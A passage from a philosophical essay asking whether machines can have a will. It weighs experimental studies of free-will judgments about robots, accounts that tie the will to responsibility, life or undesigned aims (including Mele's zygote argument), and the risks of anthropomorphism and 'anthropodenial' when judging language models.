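The wording may partly explain this result. Readers were told that the unconscious machine didn't "consciously deliberate about what to do". Some may have concluded that it didn't deliberate at all, which would make it natural to deny that it decided.

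Nahmias, Allen and Loveall avoided this wording in a later study, *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* They gave 278 students a description of humanoid robots that either had conscious experiences or only appeared to have them, and didn't mention deliberation. The students rated the conscious robots higher on free will, but by only about 0.3 of a point on a seven-point scale, which barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .05). They thought the two kinds of robot were about equally able to reason and reflect. Shepherd's effect was much larger, perhaps partly because his readers pictured a machine that never thinks before it acts. We can't be sure, because the studies also differed in other ways, such as only one telling a story about a wallet.

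Students who more strongly believed that the robots could feel emotions, including guilt and pride, tended to rate their free will higher. Ratings of free will were almost unrelated to whether students thought the robots could experience smells or sounds. After the researchers accounted for the emotion ratings, describing the robots as conscious made no further difference. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people see free agents as beings to whom things can matter, and that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. This explanation is plausible, but the students rated emotion and free will in the same questionnaire, so those who thought of the robots as more like people may simply have rated both higher.

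Other findings suggest that usage doesn't always connect willing with feeling. According to Scientific American, a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people said God can think, remember and plan, but not that God can feel pleasure, pain or fear. Later research found the same pattern for Google. Planning isn't quite the same as deciding, and people may have used the word loosely when talking about a company. Still, they attributed much of what a will does without attributing any feeling.

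In another of Shepherd's experiments, a character called Jim has no conscious vision on his right side, though his brain still processes what is there. A man sneaks up on that side and sneers, and Jim punches him on the nose. Of the 59 people who said Jim wasn't aware of punching the man, 21 still agreed that he decided to do it.

### How far usage binds a definition

Shepherd has a good reason to take such judgments seriously, since a theory that ignores them may be about something else. But he accepts that the best theory may have to reject some of them, and asks only that philosophers justify doing so.

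Usage deserves the most weight where people apply a word confidently to cases they know. For centuries, many people called whales fish. Zoologists needed ordinary usage to know that trout and herring were among the things to explain, but that usage didn't settle whether whales belonged with them. Similarly, a definition of the will has to fit the man choosing his pudding, but it has more latitude with robots that nobody has met. In another study by Nahmias and colleagues, 324 students read about either robots or humans who did the same things, such as putting back one of two boxes of cereal in a shop. The students rated the humans as having much more free will, but they rated the robots near the middle of the scale on average, which suggests that many weren't sure what to say.

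Most of these questions were also about free will or responsibility. People who refuse to call a robot free may mean that they wouldn't blame it, rather than that it never settled on anything.

### Responsibility

Moral responsibility may be the closest thing to a uniquely human trait, since hardly anyone thinks a cat can be guilty of murder. But not all people are responsible for what they do. P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* that holding someone responsible means being prone to attitudes such as resentment and indignation when she disregards the demands we make of one another. We tend to suspend these attitudes towards someone suffering from an insane delusion. He thought parents of young children have to compromise between managing a child and resenting or thanking her as they would an adult, and that the balance shifts as she grows up.

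If responsibility were part of having a will, neither a small child nor a man acting on a delusion would have much of one, yet both can make decisions and act on them. A three-year-old who hides a biscuit behind her back has evidently decided to keep it. Her parents may blame her a little, mostly to teach her to take responsibility when she is older. A man who falsely believes that his neighbour is poisoning him may decide to move house, save up for two years, and go. He has carried out his decision with more persistence than most people show, whether or not anyone could fairly blame him for the harm it did his family.

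Conversely, people sometimes hold someone responsible for an act they don't think he decided to do. Shepherd told some participants that Jim couldn't consciously control his left hand, which then punched a man who had sneered at Jim. When the story said that Jim was violent and proud of it, people tended to agree that he was responsible for the punch (an average of 4.03 out of 6), but not that he had decided to throw it (3.06). Shepherd suspects that they disliked Jim and wanted to blame him. This is probably right, and it is a reason not to use judgments of blame to find out who has a will.

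Responsibility may well require a will. Judges assume it does, and List notes that they distinguish a premeditated crime from harm that someone causes while sleepwalking. But responsibility also requires things that a will doesn't, such as understanding what other people can reasonably demand. So we can agree that punishing a robot would be absurd without concluding that it has no will.

### Being alive

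Kant once restricted the will to living beings. List reports a more recent version of this view from Keith Farnsworth, who thinks that present-day robots lack free will mainly because they are not "Kantian wholes". The phrase comes from Kant's description of organisms, in which each part exists both for the sake of the others and because of them. The heart pumps blood to the lungs, the lungs supply the heart with oxygen, and each would soon die alone. A robot's arm and battery do not depend on each other in this way, since they are made in different factories and can be stored separately for years.

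Every human being has this kind of organisation, including newborn babies and people in a coma, but so does an oak tree. Being alive therefore doesn't distinguish people from other organisms, and it plainly isn't enough for a will, though it might be necessary. A living thing has to keep working to stay alive, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else wants. A thermostat, by contrast, doesn't need the room to be warm. One could argue that willing something requires having aims of one's own, and that only something with needs of its own can have such aims.

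The argument explains why hunger and fear are the animal's own motives. It works less well for decisions unrelated to survival, such as which novel to read next, and for people who knowingly give up their lives for others. Soldiers and hunger strikers perform some of the most determined acts of will. A defender can reply that people acquired the ability to decide by being organisms that had to look after themselves. But how people acquired an ability isn't necessarily a condition for having it.

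It is also unclear how much of its own maintenance a body has to do. A woman who needs dialysis three times a week depends on a machine to stay alive, yet nobody thinks her decisions are any less her own. Engineers could also build a robot that looked for power when its battery ran low and replaced its worn parts. If that is enough, machines could meet the condition, and we would have to find out which ones do. If the body has to be made of biological cells, the condition needs a further reason why cells matter to deciding.

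### Aims that nobody else chose

Designers give machines their aims, which *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* counts against free will in AI. But nobody designed people or crows, so the lack of a designer can't set people apart from crows. We can more easily judge whether having a designer matters at all by considering a human being whom somebody did design.

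Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, so she can work out what a given fertilised egg, or zygote, will grow into. She assembles one atom by atom in a woman, Mary. It grows into Ernie, a mentally healthy man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later, he deliberates rationally, judges that a certain action would be best, and does it for that reason. His action brings about the event, as Diana planned.

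Mele uses the story in an argument about freedom:

1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible.
2. If determinism is true, ordinary people do not differ from Ernie in any way that matters for freedom or responsibility.
3. So, if determinism is true, ordinary people do not act freely and are not morally responsible.

Philosophers disagree about where, if anywhere, this argument goes wrong. John Martin Fischer rejects the first step. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he considers a version in which Ernie's ordinary parents conceive him because they want him to do a certain thing thirty years later. Their intentions seem irrelevant to whether he is responsible when he does it. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer agrees with Mele that someone's responsibility depends on her history, but still thinks compatibilists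 can answer the argument. Other compatibilists accept that Ernie isn't free but reject the second step, because nobody planned what ordinary people would do. Kearns (2012), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, examines four ways of understanding the argument and rejects them all. Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, suggests that even if Ernie isn't free, this may be because he didn't create himself, not because his universe is deterministic. Nobody creates herself, so in that case nobody would be free in any universe.

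None of this casts doubt on whether Ernie has a will. In the story, he deliberates, reaches a conclusion and acts on it. Both sides rely on this, since there would be no puzzle about his freedom if he had merely twitched. Suppose another zygote with the same structure as Ernie's formed by chance and grew into a man who led an identical life. If a will required aims that no designer had set, this man would have a will and Ernie would not, which is very hard to believe when they deliberate in the same way and give the same reasons.

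Diana acted once and then left Ernie alone. If she had instead moved his limbs by remote control, she would have settled what he did. Likewise, a drone has no more will than a puppet if a pilot on the ground chooses each target, but a drone that chose its own targets could settle something, even if engineers had given it the aim of guarding a coast. So having a will depends more on who or what settles the action than on where the aims came from.

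The source of someone's aims may matter a great deal for blame, but even there it needn't excuse them. Frankfurt considered an addict who is delighted with his addiction, which someone else deliberately caused. In Frankfurt's view, both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick different switches for the same light at the same moment are each fully responsible for turning it on.

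Ordinary people seem less concerned about designers than one might expect. Nahmias and colleagues told some of their students that the robots learned from experience, and others that programmers had given the robots everything they needed to know. This made no detectable difference to how much free will the students thought the robots had. But the students may have assumed that all robots merely follow a program, whatever they were told.

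### Asking too little and asking too much

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased each other, fought or hid. Since people find motives in moving shapes, they will also find them in a chatbot that writes "I've decided".

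In 1894 the zoologist and psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against this kind of mistake, now known as Morgan's canon. It says that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by putting his head under the latch and lifting it. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony first lifted the latch by accident while looking out through the railings, and only gradually came to do it quickly. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't rule out the higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher ability. The devaluation tests on rats provide such evidence.

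The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that scientists were so afraid of anthropomorphism that they made the opposite mistake. He called this mistake "anthropodenial", meaning a refusal to see humanlike traits in other animals, or animal-like traits in people. He argued that when closely related species behave alike, the simplest assumption is that their mental processes are similar too, since otherwise evolution would have had to produce the same behaviour in two different ways. This is a good argument about chimpanzees, but it doesn't apply to language models, which share no ancestors with people and produce humanlike sentences because their developers trained them on human writing.

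The philosopher Cameron Buckner described a different mistake, "anthropofabulation", which is measuring other creatures against an exaggerated picture of what humans can do. We can make the same mistake about machines as about animals. Blum and Blum, two researchers whom List mentions, give an extreme example when they define free will as "the ability to violate physics", which neither computers nor people have. People's states also have causes, people don't choose their basic aims, and they can give wrong accounts of why they acted, so denying that a machine has a will for any of these reasons would be a milder case of the same mistake.

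Expecting language models to give the same answer when someone rewords a question may also be asking too much. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble that might save everyone or no one, 72% chose the certain option. When the same certain option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it. So giving different answers to reworded questions doesn't by itself show that something has no beliefs or makes no choices. A model might still be so much less consistent than people that the comparison fails, but researchers would have to put the same questions to both to show that.

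Morgan's canon and Buckner's warning are compatible, because the canon is about how much evidence we need for an ability and the warning is about how demanding our idea of that ability should be. Suppose that a language-model agent chooses the train over the plane, then switches to the plane when the user complains about the journey time. A sceptic who takes the switch as proof that the agent never decided anything is asking for more firmness than people have, since they often fail to do what they intended. If the agent keeps to the train instead, an enthusiast who says that it has made up its mind needs more evidence, because it may only be repeating the last option on its list. A researcher could check that by putting the plane last.
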